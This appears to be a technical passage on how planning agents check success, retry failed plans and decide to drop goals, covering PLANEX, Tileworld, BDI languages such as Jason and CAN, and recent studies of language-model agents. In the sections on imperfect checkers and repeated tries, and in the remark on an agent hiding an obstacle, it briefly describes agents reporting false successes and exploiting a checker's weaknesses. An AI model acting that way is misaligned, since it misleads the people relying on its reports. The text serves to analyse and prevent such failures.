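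The same procedure can correct a badly made plan. STRIPS occasionally produced a detour, in which one action exactly undid the one before it. Since the situation is the same before and after such a detour, PLANEX finds the later kernel true straight away and skips both actions.

PLANEX thus tests more than a success condition. In a triangle table for the hungry cat, the kernel for the second jump would include the condition that there is food on the table, so the cat would not have jumped onto the empty table. But STRIPS can construct a triangle table only because it has a description of what every action needs and changes, which the plans in a BDI library usually lack.

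### A plan that starts from a mistaken model

PLANEX tests the kernels against the robot's model, so it too depends on the model staying accurate. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) worked through an anticipated run in which the model contains three errors. The robot's task is to push boxes B1, B2 and B3 together. B1 is already next to B2, but the model gives the wrong position for B1. The model also omits another box, B5, which is in the way, and describes a closed door as open.

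STRIPS makes a six-step plan: go to B1, push it to B2, go into the next room, go to B3, push it into the first room, and push it to B2.

1. On its way to B1, the robot bumps into B5. It backs away, takes a picture and adds B5 to the model. The kernel for the first step is still true, so the robot repeats the step and plans a route around B5.
2. The robot arrives where it expects B1 but touches nothing. It takes another picture and corrects the position of B1. PLANEX can now prove that B1 is next to B2, and it skips the second step.
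3. The robot goes to the door and finds it closed. Once it has corrected the model, no kernel is true. PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, and STRIPS finds a way to fetch B3 through a third room.
4. The robot carries out this detour and brings B3 into the first room. The kernel for the last step of the original plan is true again, so the robot pushes B3 to B2 and the task is complete.

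In each case, the action's program detected the discrepancy and corrected the model before PLANEX tested the kernels again. If the program for going to B1 had recorded that the robot was next to the box without checking, PLANEX would have gone on to the push. The triangle table specifies which facts the executor should test, but the action programs have to supply the observations.

Fikes and colleagues also report a run with the physical robot, Shakey, which was supposed to cross one room to reach another but found a box blocking the second door. Their version of the triangle table uses variables for the rooms and doors, so PLANEX could apply the same plan to a different route, and Shakey reached its destination through a fourth room.

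They also considered making a new plan after every step, which would have removed many of the problems of monitoring, but decided it would take too long. STRIPS needed 12 minutes and 26 seconds to find a seven-step plan for pushing three boxes together in an environment described by about 160 logical statements. Reusing parts of earlier plans reduced this to three minutes, which was still a long wait between steps.

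Testing the kernels took considerable computing time because PLANEX had to call a theorem prover to decide whether a fact followed from the model. Because many facts appear in several kernels, Fikes organised the search so that PLANEX tests each table entry at most once per pass. When the theorem prover cannot prove a fact, PLANEX rules out every kernel that contains it. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) still considered the reasons for the tables relevant and began to develop the tables into a general language for programming robots.

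Monitoring of this kind deals with one failure at a time. Fikes and colleagues also discussed what a system could do when an action consistently fails to produce one of its expected effects. It could remove the effect from the action's description, restrict the action to circumstances in which it works, or change the action itself. They had no algorithm for this and observed that the problem arises only with real robots, because a simulated action always does what its description specifies.

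### How often to stop and check

An agent can test its success condition before it acts, after every step, when the plan ends, or some time later. Testing before the plan ends can save the agent unnecessary steps, but an agent that only has to avoid a false report needs just one test, at the end. For a ten-step plan, testing before every step and again at the end takes eleven tests.

Looking up a fact in a belief base is so quick that eleven tests take little longer than one. Making a new observation can take much longer. A cat that surveys the room after every jump may spend more time looking than jumping. Some observations also disturb what is being observed, as when a cook opens the oven to see whether a cake has risen. If the agent finds that something has changed, it may also have to reconsider its plan, which can take longer than the observation.

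Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied what an agent loses by reconsidering. They used Tileworld, which Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had described the year before in *Introducing the Tileworld*. Tileworld simulates a robot in surroundings that change unpredictably, and an experimenter can adjust both the robot and the surroundings. Pollack and Ringuette expected an agent's best strategy to depend largely on the characteristics of its environment.

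Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version, a grid with obstacles on which holes appear and disappear. The agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. They measured an agent's effectiveness as the points it scored divided by the points available. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to plan. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step.

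The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because their plans usually remained good and the cautious agents lost time confirming this. In a fast-changing world, the cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or that a better one had appeared. As Pollack and Ringuette had expected, neither policy was best everywhere.

Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plan until a particular event occurred, such as the disappearance of their target hole. These agents did better than agents that ignored every change until the end of the plan. Checking whether one hole has disappeared takes much less work than making a new plan. At every step, an agent can therefore test the few facts its plan depends on, and reconsider the plan only when one of them has changed. PLANEX works in much the same way.

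The agents in these experiments had complete and accurate information about the grid and spent no time obtaining it. The results therefore concern the time spent thinking, and do not show how often an agent should look when looking takes time or the sensors are unreliable. The bold agents also lost only points when they finished a useless plan, and they did not have to report whether they had reached a hole.

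### What one imperfect check achieves

Even a fresh observation can mislead, so a checker will sometimes accept failed runs and reject successful ones. To see how this affects an agent's reports, suppose the agent completes 100 plans, of which 80 achieve their goal. Its checker accepts 95% of the runs that achieved the goal and 30% of those that did not.

| | Accepted | Sent back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
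| Goal achieved | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Goal not achieved | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | **82** | **18** | **100** |

Without a check, the agent would report success 100 times and be wrong 20 times. With the check, it reports success 82 times and is wrong 6 times, so the share of wrong reports falls from 20% to about 7%. However, the agent has to run 100 checks, and it wrongly sends back 4 good runs.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the loss each mistake causes. Suppose each check adds a loss of 1 unit and needlessly repeating a good run adds 10. Checking then adds 100 + 4 × 10 = 140 units of loss and avoids 14 wrong reports, so it is worthwhile if a wrong report causes a loss of more than 10 units. The loss from repetition may be far greater than 10 units, for example when an agent repeats a payment and charges the customer twice.

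The result also depends on how often completed plans succeed. If *p* is the proportion of runs that achieve the goal, *a* the proportion of these that the checker accepts, and *b* the proportion of failed runs that it accepts, then an accepted run has achieved its goal with probability

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In the example, this is 0.76 / 0.82, or about 93%. If only half of the plans achieved their goal, the same checker would accept an average of 62.5 runs out of 100, 15 of them wrongly, and 24% of the agent's reports of success would be false. If 95 out of 100 plans achieved their goal, the checker would reject an average of 4.75 successful runs and 3.5 failed ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong.

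In the extreme case, the agent tests the success condition against beliefs that the plan itself has written. This test accepts every completed run, so *a* and *b* are both 1, the formula gives *p*, and the agent makes the same 20 wrong reports as it would without a check. Improving such a checker, whether it is a sensor, a script or a language model, requires evidence that differs between successful and failed runs.

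### Effects that come late or do not last

A check shows at most whether the condition held when the agent made the observation. This is a problem especially when a plan's effects take time. Suppose an agent's goal is for a customer to have a certain book, and its plan is to order the book from a shop. When the plan ends, the book is still in the warehouse, so the success condition is false, even though the plan has worked and the agent has nothing useful left to do.

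In this situation, a CAN agent would start the plan again and order a second copy. The programmer can prevent this by adding a guard that allows an order only if none is pending. The goal then remains active, with no plan to carry out, until the book arrives. A failure condition that becomes true after, say, two weeks keeps the agent from waiting forever.

The agent could instead test for an earlier sign, such as the shop's confirmation. It would get an answer the same day, but the confirmation would only show that the order was placed, not that the parcel was delivered. If the programmer uses the confirmation as the success condition, the agent will report success even when the parcel gets lost. If the programmer uses delivery as the condition and sets the deadline too early, the agent will count late parcels as failures. A later deadline reduces this error, but anybody who depends on the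 result has to wait longer.

Effects can also disappear. Once a CAN interpreter has ended a goal as achieved, it no longer checks whether the goal's success condition holds. A cat that skids across the table and off the other side is at the food only for an instant. Even an interpreter with perfect information would end the goal as achieved at that instant. To exclude such cases, the programmer can require the condition to hold for a certain length of time.

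A final test has to cover every part of the goal, including the parts achieved early, because later steps in a long plan or somebody else may undo them. In Fikes's run, for example, a person might move B1 away from B2 while the robot is fetching B3. The robot's last push would still put B3 next to B2, so a test for that effect alone would pass. If the robot had noticed the change and corrected its model, PLANEX would not accept the task as complete, because the last row of the triangle table also requires B1 to be next to B2.

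If a condition must stay true after the agent has achieved it, the agent needs a maintenance goal. Harland and colleagues write one as `maintain(k, m, S, F)`. Once the context `k` is true, the agent keeps the condition `m` true until `S` or `F` holds. `S` means that the goal has served its purpose. Whenever the agent believes that `m` has become false, it adopts an achievement goal to restore it. If it can predict that `m` will become false, it can also adopt a goal to prevent this. A rover might recharge its battery when the charge is low, or drive less to keep the charge from getting low.

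Such a goal keeps the agent checking while it is active, but the condition can still fail at times. Harland and colleagues allow for failures between repairs, and they expect an agent's predictions to be unreliable and limited in range. Where continuous monitoring would use too many resources, the agent can check again just before somebody uses the result. For example, a rover that charged its battery in the morning can read the charge again before it leaves its base.

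## Trying again when the plan has ended and the goal has not been reached

An agent may have to try again because a step failed or because its plan ended without reaching the goal. A step fails when an action does not work, a test comes out false, or the agent has no usable plan for a subgoal. The agent then cannot go on with its plan, so every interpreter needs some response to a failed step. In the second case, every step has worked but the success condition `s` is still false. Nothing has stopped the plan, so an interpreter detects the unmet goal only by testing `s` when the plan has ended.

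### Systems that respond only to failed steps

Most BDI systems retry only after a failed step. According to Sardina and Padgham, when a plan fails, the interpreter tries other plans for the same goal until one runs to its end or none is left. Their language, CANPLAN2, still works this way for goals without conditions.

The original AgentSpeak allows an agent to drop the whole intention as soon as the next step is impossible. Jason instead creates a failure event, `-!g`. Bordini and Hübner's *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* specifies that the agent tries again only if the programmer has written a plan for that event, and otherwise drops the intention. This mechanism does not detect an unmet goal, so the declarative pattern needs its final test, `?g`.

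The software around language models mostly has the same bias. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists what several agent frameworks do after a failed tool call. A plugin for Google's ADK retries the tool up to three times and adds guidance for reflecting on the error. LangChain has components for handling tool errors and retries, OpenAI's Agents SDK turns the error into a message to the model, and Claude Code lets a programmer add context. None of these handlers runs if every call succeeds but the goal is still unmet.

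The model itself could notice that something is wrong, but it does so less reliably without an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into the tools of language-model agents. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without any fault, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault. A wrong value differs from an unmet goal in that a tool has malfunctioned, but in both cases the agent sees only calls that returned normally.

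### One task, six ways of trying again

Suppose the hungry cat has two plans for reaching food, `go(table)` and `go(shelf)`. Neither has a condition on its use, and the interpreter always takes the first plan available, starting with `go(table)`. The cat believes the food is on the table. In one run, the food is actually on the shelf, and the cat can see this once it is on the table. In the other, the food is on the table, but the cat slips on its first attempt to get there and would succeed on the second.

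| Mechanism | Food on the shelf | Food on the table, but the cat slips once |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after failed steps only | Table. Ends as achieved, without food. | Slips, shelf. Ends as achieved, without food. |
| Basic Jason pattern | Table. Gives up. | Slips. Gives up. |
| Jason with backtracking | Table, table, table, and so on. | Slips, table. Reaches the food. |
| Jason with exclusive backtracking | Table, shelf. Reaches the food. | Slips, shelf. Gives up. |
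| CAN | Table, table, table, and so on. | Slips, shelf, table. Reaches the food. |
| Planner inside a declarative goal | Table, shelf. Reaches the food. | Slips, table. Reaches the food. |

The first mechanism strikes out plans as it tries them. In CAN's notation, the interpreter turns the set of plans into

`go(table) ▷ {go(shelf)}`

which means "go to the table, and if that fails, use what is in the set". When the cat slips, only `{go(shelf)}` remains, so the cat cannot try the table again. When the cat reaches the table, the interpreter discards the set, although the cat has never tried the shelf.

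CAN's restart with the full set of plans helps the cat that slipped reach its goal, after a useless visit to the shelf. It does not help the cat on the empty table, because the interpreter removes only plans that fail. A plan that finishes without achieving the goal is available again immediately, so an interpreter that always takes the first usable plan will choose it every time. Winikoff and colleagues do not specify how to choose between usable plans, so another interpreter might pick the shelf.

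CANPLAN2 puts tighter limits on when an agent leaves a stuck plan. The interpreter switches only if another plan can take a step. Otherwise, the agent keeps its place and waits, since the obstacle may go away. The interpreter also restarts the full set of plans only if the agent is not already at its start. If the restarted set has no usable plan, the goal stays blocked, and the agent may then give up this subgoal for another way of reaching its larger goal.

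In Jason, an extra plan for the failure event makes the agent backtrack, but the agent keeps no record of what it has tried. Hübner and colleagues note that it may select the same plan and fail again. Williams warns students about the same loop in *Goal-based programming*. The programmer can prevent the loop with better conditions. If `go(table)` required the belief `foodat(table)`, the cat would not choose it again after seeing the empty table.

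Exclusive backtracking instead lets the agent try each plan only once. For the cat, the pattern amounts to:

```
+!atfood : atfood <- true.
+!atfood : not tried(table)
         <- +tried(table); go(table); ?atfood.
+!atfood : not tried(shelf)
         <- +tried(shelf); go(shelf); ?atfood.
-!atfood : true <- !atfood.
+atfood  : true <- -tried(table); -tried(shelf);
                   .dropGoal(atfood, true).
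```

The pattern in Hübner and colleagues' paper does not include the final tests. Without them, the cat would stop at the empty table as if it had succeeded, so the programmer has to add them to the original plans. The agent removes the marks only when it comes to believe `atfood`, so if both plans fail, the marks stay in the belief base and the cat cannot use either plan the next time it is hungry.

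The last mechanism searches for a new course of action. In CANPLAN2, a programmer can write `Plan(P)` around part of a program. Before the agent takes a step of `P`, the interpreter uses the agent's beliefs and plan library to simulate what could follow. The agent takes the step only if some continuation reaches the end of `P`. If `P` is the search for food followed by the test `?atfood`, that continuation must bring the cat to food.

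At first, the simulation predicts that `go(table)` will work. Once the cat sees the food on the shelf, no continuation of the old plan passes the test, so the planning goal fails. Sardina and Padgham's language does not repair failed planning goals, which they list as a limitation. But if the programmer has placed the planning goal inside a declarative goal, the declarative goal starts it again. The new search uses the cat's new beliefs and finds `go(shelf)`. If the cat slips instead, its beliefs about the food don't change, and the search correctly returns `go(table)`.

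The planner depends on those beliefs. If the cat could not see the shelf from the table, the simulation could not show that any plan leads to food, and the cat would stay where it was. With exclusive backtracking, the cat would have gone to look. CANPLAN2's planner is also limited to combinations that the plan library allows. A planner such as STRIPS can find sequences that no programmer wrote down, but the search usually takes longer.

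The best mechanism depends on why the last try failed. Repeating the plan makes sense if it failed through bad luck, such as a slip. If the food is somewhere else, the plan will fail every time, and the agent needs a different plan or a corrected belief. An agent that does not know the cause can repeat a plan once or twice and then rule it out, although none of the six mechanisms does this as described.

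### How a goal can repeat for ever

CAN's rules don't limit the number of restarts, and the interpreter doesn't count them. Suppose the food is behind glass. The cat can see it, so `nofood` is false, but can never reach it, so `atfood` is false too. If the cat can always carry out one of its plans, it will keep trying forever.

A CAN goal can also repeat without the agent acting. If no plan is usable, the set fails immediately, the interpreter restores it, and it fails again, until some belief changes. CANPLAN2 prevents this because a blocked goal does not restart from a set that is already full, but it does not prevent the cat from running back and forth in front of the glass. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that their restart rule assumes a usable plan has a reasonable chance of achieving the goal, and that an agent can become overcommitted if it does not.

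In practice, something outside the plans has to end the repetition. An outer goal may succeed or fail, for instance when somebody feeds the cat by hand. The programmer can also write a limit into the failure condition:

`f = nofood ∨ tries(6)`

Each plan starts by increasing the count of tries. This condition allows five tries, because the interpreter checks `f` continuously and stops the sixth before its first action. If the plans increased the count in their last step instead, a plan that got stuck halfway would not be counted, and the limit might never take effect. A deadline works similarly. Reaching either limit ends the goal as failed but doesn't show that it was impossible.

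Frameworks for language-model agents often contain such limits. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) notes that they include loop detectors and caps on the number of steps.

### What repeated tries add

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *n* tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A plan that works 60% of the time would succeed within three tries in 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of cases. This is the usual argument for retrying, and it holds for slips.

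Now suppose that 30% of cases can never succeed, for example because a customer's account is closed. In the other 70%, each try succeeds with probability 6/7. A single try still succeeds in 60% of all cases, so first-try results alone can't distinguish the two situations.

| Tries allowed | Success if all tries are independent | Success if 30% of cases can never work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
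| 2 | 84% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 69.8% |

In the second situation, a failed try is evidence that the case is hopeless. One failure raises the probability of a hopeless case from 30% to 75%, so the next try has only a 21% chance of succeeding. After two failures, that probability is 95%, and the third try has a 4% chance of succeeding. By then, the agent would do better to find out whether the account exists than to try again.

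Tries by language-model agents are often not independent either, because the record of one try becomes part of the input for the next. Gumaan cites a model by Yang (2026), fitted to results on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software problems. According to the model, assuming independence overstates the success rate within three tries by 17.4 percentage points.

These figures hold only if the agent knows when it has succeeded. If its checker is imperfect, each extra try is another chance to accept a failure. The checker from the earlier example accepts 95% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones. If the goal is impossible and the checker's errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of accepting at least one of five tries. Even a checker that accepts only 5% of failed runs would have a 23% chance.

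The next table shows the first checker's results on 100 tasks, 30 of which are impossible. The agent stops at the first try that the checker accepts, and every new try starts from the same initial state.

| Tries allowed | Reports of success | True | False | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 57.0 | 12.0 | 17% |
| 3 | 89.5 | 66.3 | 23.2 | 26% |
| 5 | 95.0 | 66.5 | 28.5 | 30% |
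| No limit | 100.0 | 66.5 | 33.5 | 34% |

Two extra tries add about nine true successes and eleven false ones. Removing the limit on tries then adds almost no true successes and another ten false ones. If each try has the same chance of wrongly passing the check, a loop that runs until something passes will eventually report success on every impossible task. The same applies to product loops such as `/goal`, which send a language-model agent back to work until a check passes.

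The errors of a real checker may depend on one another. A script that tests only whether a file exists will reject a plan that leaves no file however often the agent repeats it, so repetition adds no false successes. An agent that changes its approach after each rejection is more likely to get a false success, because it may end up creating an empty file. Varying the approach makes retries useful, but it also helps the agent find the checker's weaknesses. It therefore helps to keep a different, stricter check for the end and not let its result trigger another try.

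### Effects that the last try left behind

A program in a conventional logic language can backtrack freely, because a failed attempt has changed nothing outside the program. Hübner and colleagues point out that an agent's actions change its environment, and that backtracking does not undo those changes.

Suppose an agent sends a payment, and the connection breaks after the bank charges the customer but before it replies. The agent records a failed step, and if it tries again, the customer pays twice. The same can happen when an agent tries again because its goal is unmet, as with the book that a CAN agent would order twice.

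A plan that stops halfway causes a different problem. Suppose an agent has to move 100 euros from account A to account B and does so in two steps.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 0 |
| After taking 100 from A | 400 | 0 |
| The step that adds 100 to B fails | 400 | 0 |
| After running the whole plan again | 300 | 100 |

The success condition "B has received 100" is now true, and 100 euros are missing.

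One remedy is to use idempotent actions, which have the same effect whether the agent performs them once or several times. Setting a switch to "on" is idempotent, but toggling it is not, because a second toggle undoes the first. A bank can make payments idempotent by accepting a reference number with each request and carrying out only one payment per number. The agent has to choose the number before the first try and reuse it for every retry, since the bank would treat a new number as a new payment.

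Another remedy is to undo the effects before starting again. Jason's failure event is meant for this, and Bordini and Hübner call the plan that responds to it a clean-up plan. For the transfer, a programmer could write:

```
-!transferred : taken(100)
    <- return_to_A(100); -taken(100); !transferred.
-!transferred : true <- !transferred.
```

The main plan adds the belief `taken(100)` after the first step. If the second step fails, the agent puts the money back and then begins again. If the clean-up step `return_to_A` also fails, Jason does not create another failure event, so the agent drops the whole intention and the money stays missing. For changes within one system, a database transaction is safer because either all the changes take effect or none do. Neither method can undo some actions, such as sending an email that somebody has already read.

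The agent can also read the state again before it acts. CAN and the Jason patterns test the success condition before running a plan, which prevents a second payment if the agent has first updated its beliefs from the bank's records. This test is not enough for the half-finished transfer, because "B has received 100" is false both before and after the first step, so the agent also has to find out which steps it has completed. PLANEX, which works back from the goal, would have skipped the first step and added the money to B.

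An agent that reads the state before trying again still needs repeatable actions. If the first payment is still on its way, the records show no payment, and the agent sends another. If both requests carried the same reference number, the bank would recognise the second as a repeat.

### Whether language-model agents change their approach

After a failed tool call, the transcript normally contains both the call and its error message. Gumaan tested whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call. If C is the text so far, *a* the failed call, *o* the error message and π the model's probability of writing a call, the measure is

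G = log π(*a* | C) − log π(*a* | C, *a*, *o*)

A positive value means that the record has the intended effect. The value was negative for all six models, both in simulated tool calls and in program repair. When the model had to choose among four candidate calls, the probability it gave the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When it always wrote its most likely continuation, the model produced the exact failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

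To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The model was still much more likely to repeat the call, with 83% of the effect remaining. The main cause was therefore the call's text, which the model tended to copy. Telling the model not to repeat the call made no useful difference. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect and all exact repeats.

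Deleting the failed attempt and starting from a clean context produced the most repetition of any method in the study. Jason's simple backtracking does the same thing, because an agent with the same input and the same rule for choosing makes the same choice. The models in the study had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, very small for an agent, so the percentages may not hold for the large models that most products use.

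Other studies suggest that more capable agents rarely repeat a call exactly, but do not always find a different approach. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents returned to the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials after a fault, though seldom with an identical call. Changing an argument can correct a mistake or repeat it in a new form. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tool use, therefore measures separately whether an agent adjusts its parameters, switches to another approach, or escapes from identical repetition. Weaker models tended to get stuck in loops after an error, and training on scientific tasks reduced their redundant calls. Gumaan also cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that agents struggle to form another plan after an outside failure, even when the task can still be solved.

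The most direct evidence on current models comes from a study of robots controlled by language-model agents. *LEAF* (2026) started fresh agents from the same failed first attempts and varied what the agents were told. Agents told only that the attempt had failed repeated the poor choice. In one task, they never removed a transparent lid. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 recovered better when given a measurement of the error. Information about the hidden cause also helped agents recover.

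Agents in *LEAF* also did better when they kept the history of earlier attempts. In paired runs, they solved 20% of the single-cause problems only with the history and 1% only without it. This is compatible with Gumaan's result, because both studies found that a clean restart discards information the agent needs to choose differently. For a large model, the benefit of that information seems to outweigh the risk of copying earlier attempts. A harness can provide it by describing what the agent tried and measuring the result again, without including the exact text of a failed call.

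A better second try can still undo part of what the first one achieved. The robots in *LEAF* sometimes disturbed an object they had already placed. They seldom returned to a part of the plan after checking it off, and they rarely put the object back.

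## Deciding that a goal cannot be reached and dropping it

A commitment strategy is the rule for when an agent may give up a goal. It should keep the agent from pursuing an impossible goal forever, without making it abandon reachable goals at the first setback. Most commitment strategies let the agent stop once it believes the goal is impossible, but they do not specify what evidence should lead it to that belief.

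### Persistent goals and commitment strategies

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, defined a persistent goal. For an agent x and a condition p, their definition is:

```
P-GOAL(x, p) =   GOAL(x, LATER p)
               ∧ BEL(x, ¬p)
               ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p),  ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )
```

The agent wants p to be true later and believes p is false now. It must keep the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true (`□¬p`). A second version adds a reason q for having the goal, and the agent may then also drop the goal when it believes q no longer holds. Hübner and colleagues retell an example in which a robot is on its way to the fridge because its owner wants a beer. If the owner changes their mind, the robot can turn back, even though it could still reach the fridge.

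Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguished three commitment strategies. Each has the form

INTEND(AF φ) → A( INTEND(AF φ) U *c* )

where AF φ means that φ will come about on every possible future, EF φ that it will on at least one, and U means "until". An agent that intends φ keeps the intention until the condition *c* holds.

| Strategy | Condition *c* | When the agent may stop |
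|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | It believes φ. |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(EF φ) | It believes φ, or no longer believes φ possible. |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(EF φ) | It believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal. |

Later authors use the same names slightly differently. Sardina and Padgham describe a single-minded agent as one that gives up a goal it believes is impossible, whereas Rao and Georgeff's agent may stop as soon as it has no belief that the goal is possible. The definitions differ when the agent believes neither that the goal is possible nor that it is impossible. A cat in a strange house, with no idea whether there is food, could stop looking under Rao and Georgeff's condition but would have to continue under Sardina and Padgham's.

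The meaning of "open-minded" has also changed. Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent may drop an intention after any change in its goals. Because they require an agent to believe its goals are possible, it also drops an intention whenever a single-minded agent would. Hübner and colleagues' agent checks separately whether the goal has been achieved, whether it is impossible, and whether the reason for it is gone, which is close to Cohen and Levesque's second version.

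### The strategies as Jason plans

Hübner and colleagues wrote a Jason pattern for each strategy. Applied to one of the hungry cat's plans, the open-minded pattern gives:

```
+!atfood : atfood <- true.
+!atfood : foodat(table) & location(floor)
         <- jump(chair); jump(table); ?atfood.
+!atfood : true <- !atfood.                     // blind
-!atfood : true <- !atfood.                     // blind
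+atfood  : true <- .dropGoal(atfood, true).
+nofood  : true <- .dropGoal(atfood, false).    // single-minded
-hungry  : true <- .dropGoal(atfood, true).     // open-minded
```

Without the last two lines, the cat is blindly committed. It keeps the goal when it has no usable plan and tries again when a plan fails. The `nofood` line makes it single-minded, and the `-hungry` line, which runs when the cat stops believing it is hungry, makes it open-minded. Hübner and colleagues also describe a pattern with the `-hungry` line but not the `nofood` line, for goals that depend on a reason and have no failure condition.

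With `false` as its second argument, `.dropGoal` makes the larger plan that needed the goal fail. With `true`, the larger plan continues as if the cat had reached the food. If the cat has merely stopped being hungry and the next step is to eat, it will try to eat in a place without food. CAN avoids this when the goal is dropped because the outer goal's success condition has been met, since the exception then ends the outer goal as well. In Jason, the programmer can get the same result by dropping the outer goal instead of `atfood`.

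An agent that reports to someone else needs to distinguish the same cases. An errand to fetch a beer can end without an error either because the agent has brought the beer or because the person no longer wants it, but the beer has been delivered only in the first case.

### Why a failed plan proves little

A plan can fail even when its goal is achievable. The programmer may have left out a plan the agent needs, a test may be false only temporarily, or an action may fail because the agent slipped.

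A plan's failure is stronger evidence that the goal is impossible if the plan usually works when the goal is possible. If the plan succeeds with probability *p* when the goal is possible, one failure multiplies the odds that the goal is impossible by 1/(1 − *p*). Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the goal is impossible, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a plan that normally works 80% of the time fails, the odds rise to 5 to 9, or 36%. If the plan normally works only 20% of the time, its failure raises the chance to just 12%.

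After a plan fails, further failures add less evidence that the goal cannot be reached if they have the same cause, as when an agent keeps trying a route that somebody has closed. It would be better evidence if a different plan failed for a different reason.

Sometimes an agent can prove that a goal is impossible. In *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)*, Khan and Lespérance describe an agent with one blue, one yellow, one green and one red block. It can stack one block on another but cannot take a tower apart. It wants one tower with green on any colour but yellow, and another with blue on any colour but red. If it puts the blue block on the green one, it achieves the second goal but makes the first impossible, because it can only move a block with nothing on top of it.

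This proof works because the agent has a complete list of blocks and actions. If a person could lift the blue block off, the proof would no longer hold. Outside such small, closed worlds, an agent usually has to rely on something weaker than proof.

### Four substitutes for proof

| Reason for stopping | What it shows | When the agent stops wrongly | When it continues wrongly | What it should report |
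|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure condition `f` is true | The agent believes a condition that the programmer chose | The belief is false, or `f` is too broad | `f` does not cover the actual obstacle | The condition that became true |
| No applicable plan is left | The agent knows no usable method at present | Another method exists, or the obstacle is temporary | A useless plan remains applicable | No method available |
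| The budget is used up | The agent has spent the time, steps or money allowed | A little more effort would have sufficed | The goal was hopeless from the start | Unfinished |
| A person decides | The person wants the agent to stop | The person has the wrong information | Nobody has told the person about the problem | Cancelled |

A true failure condition is good evidence that a goal is impossible only if the programmer wrote it for that purpose. Sardina and Padgham give a cleaning robot the goal `Goal(¬RoomDirty, !clean, HasWork)`, which fails when the robot has other work to do. Hübner and colleagues' museum robot drops its cleaning goals as failed at sunset. In both cases the room could still become clean. An agent that reported a goal as impossible whenever its failure condition was true would mislead its user.

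When an agent has no applicable plan left for a goal, it has learned about its own abilities and present circumstances. The goal may become reachable again, so there is a case for setting it aside instead of deleting it. Khan and Lespérance's agent does this even with a goal it knows to be impossible. It marks the goal as inactive and keeps it in a list ordered by priority. Whenever the situation changes, it recalculates which goals it can pursue together. This takes more computation than deleting the goal, and Khan and Lespérance present their agent as an idealised model.

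Running out of budget is the weakest evidence that a goal cannot be reached. Suppose an agent is searching for a letter in an archive of 10,000 boxes. There is a 50% chance that the letter is there, and it is equally likely to be in any box. If the agent's budget runs out after 200 boxes and it hasn't found the letter, the chance that the letter is in the archive has fallen only to 49.5%.

The agent should therefore report that the search is unfinished and how far it got. Given a report such as "unfinished after 200 of 10,000 boxes", the reader can decide whether to continue the search. If told "impossible", they will look for another source or give up. Similarly, a program carrying out a larger plan may extend the search if a subgoal is reported as unfinished, but choose another method if it is reported as impossible.

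The program around the agent also needs a rule for when a feasibility check runs out of budget. *CURA* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer, with a gate that checks for impossible tasks before the agent begins. The gate is limited to 20 turns. On 14 tasks it reached this limit without a verdict and treated the task as feasible by default. This default avoids blocking feasible work, but it lets some impossible tasks through.

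A person can consider factors that the agent's program doesn't include, such as whether the letter is still worth finding. But that person often knows only what the agent has reported, so an agent that hides an obstacle keeps them from making an informed decision to stop.

### When another subgoal would do

Judging a subgoal correctly may not be enough to decide whether to keep pursuing it. Sardina and Padgham describe an agent that wants to quench its thirst and goes to a shop for a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottled water. They object that an AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst, while a CAN agent may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. The sensible response is to give up on the soda and buy water.

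One way to program the example is:

```
quench  : true          ← Goal(have(soda), buysoda, false); drink(soda)
quench  : inshop(water) ← Goal(have(water), buywater, false); drink(water)
buysoda : inshop(soda)  ← go(shop); pay(soda)
```

Both failure conditions are `false`, because more soda or water could always arrive. At first, the agent believes that the shop has soda and knows nothing about the water. Under the rules of CANPLAN2, Sardina and Padgham's successor to CAN, it proceeds as follows:

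1. It adopts the subgoal `have(soda)` and goes to the shop, where it sees water but no soda. It cannot carry out `pay(soda)`.
2. The interpreter restarts the plans for buying soda. The only such plan requires `inshop(soda)`, which is now false, so the subgoal is stuck.
3. The interpreter looks for another way to quench the thirst and finds that the second plan is usable. It drops `have(soda)` and adopts `have(water)`.

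If the shop had no water either, the agent would keep the soda subgoal and wait.

The agent drops the soda without believing that soda is impossible to get. A stuck subgoal, unlike one whose failure condition is true, ends only if the agent can make progress on a higher goal by other means. Sardina and Padgham call this strategy "flexible single-minded" and place it between single-minded and open-minded commitment. They prove that an agent drops a declarative goal only in one of these cases:

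- The agent believes that it has achieved the goal.
- The goal's failure condition is true.
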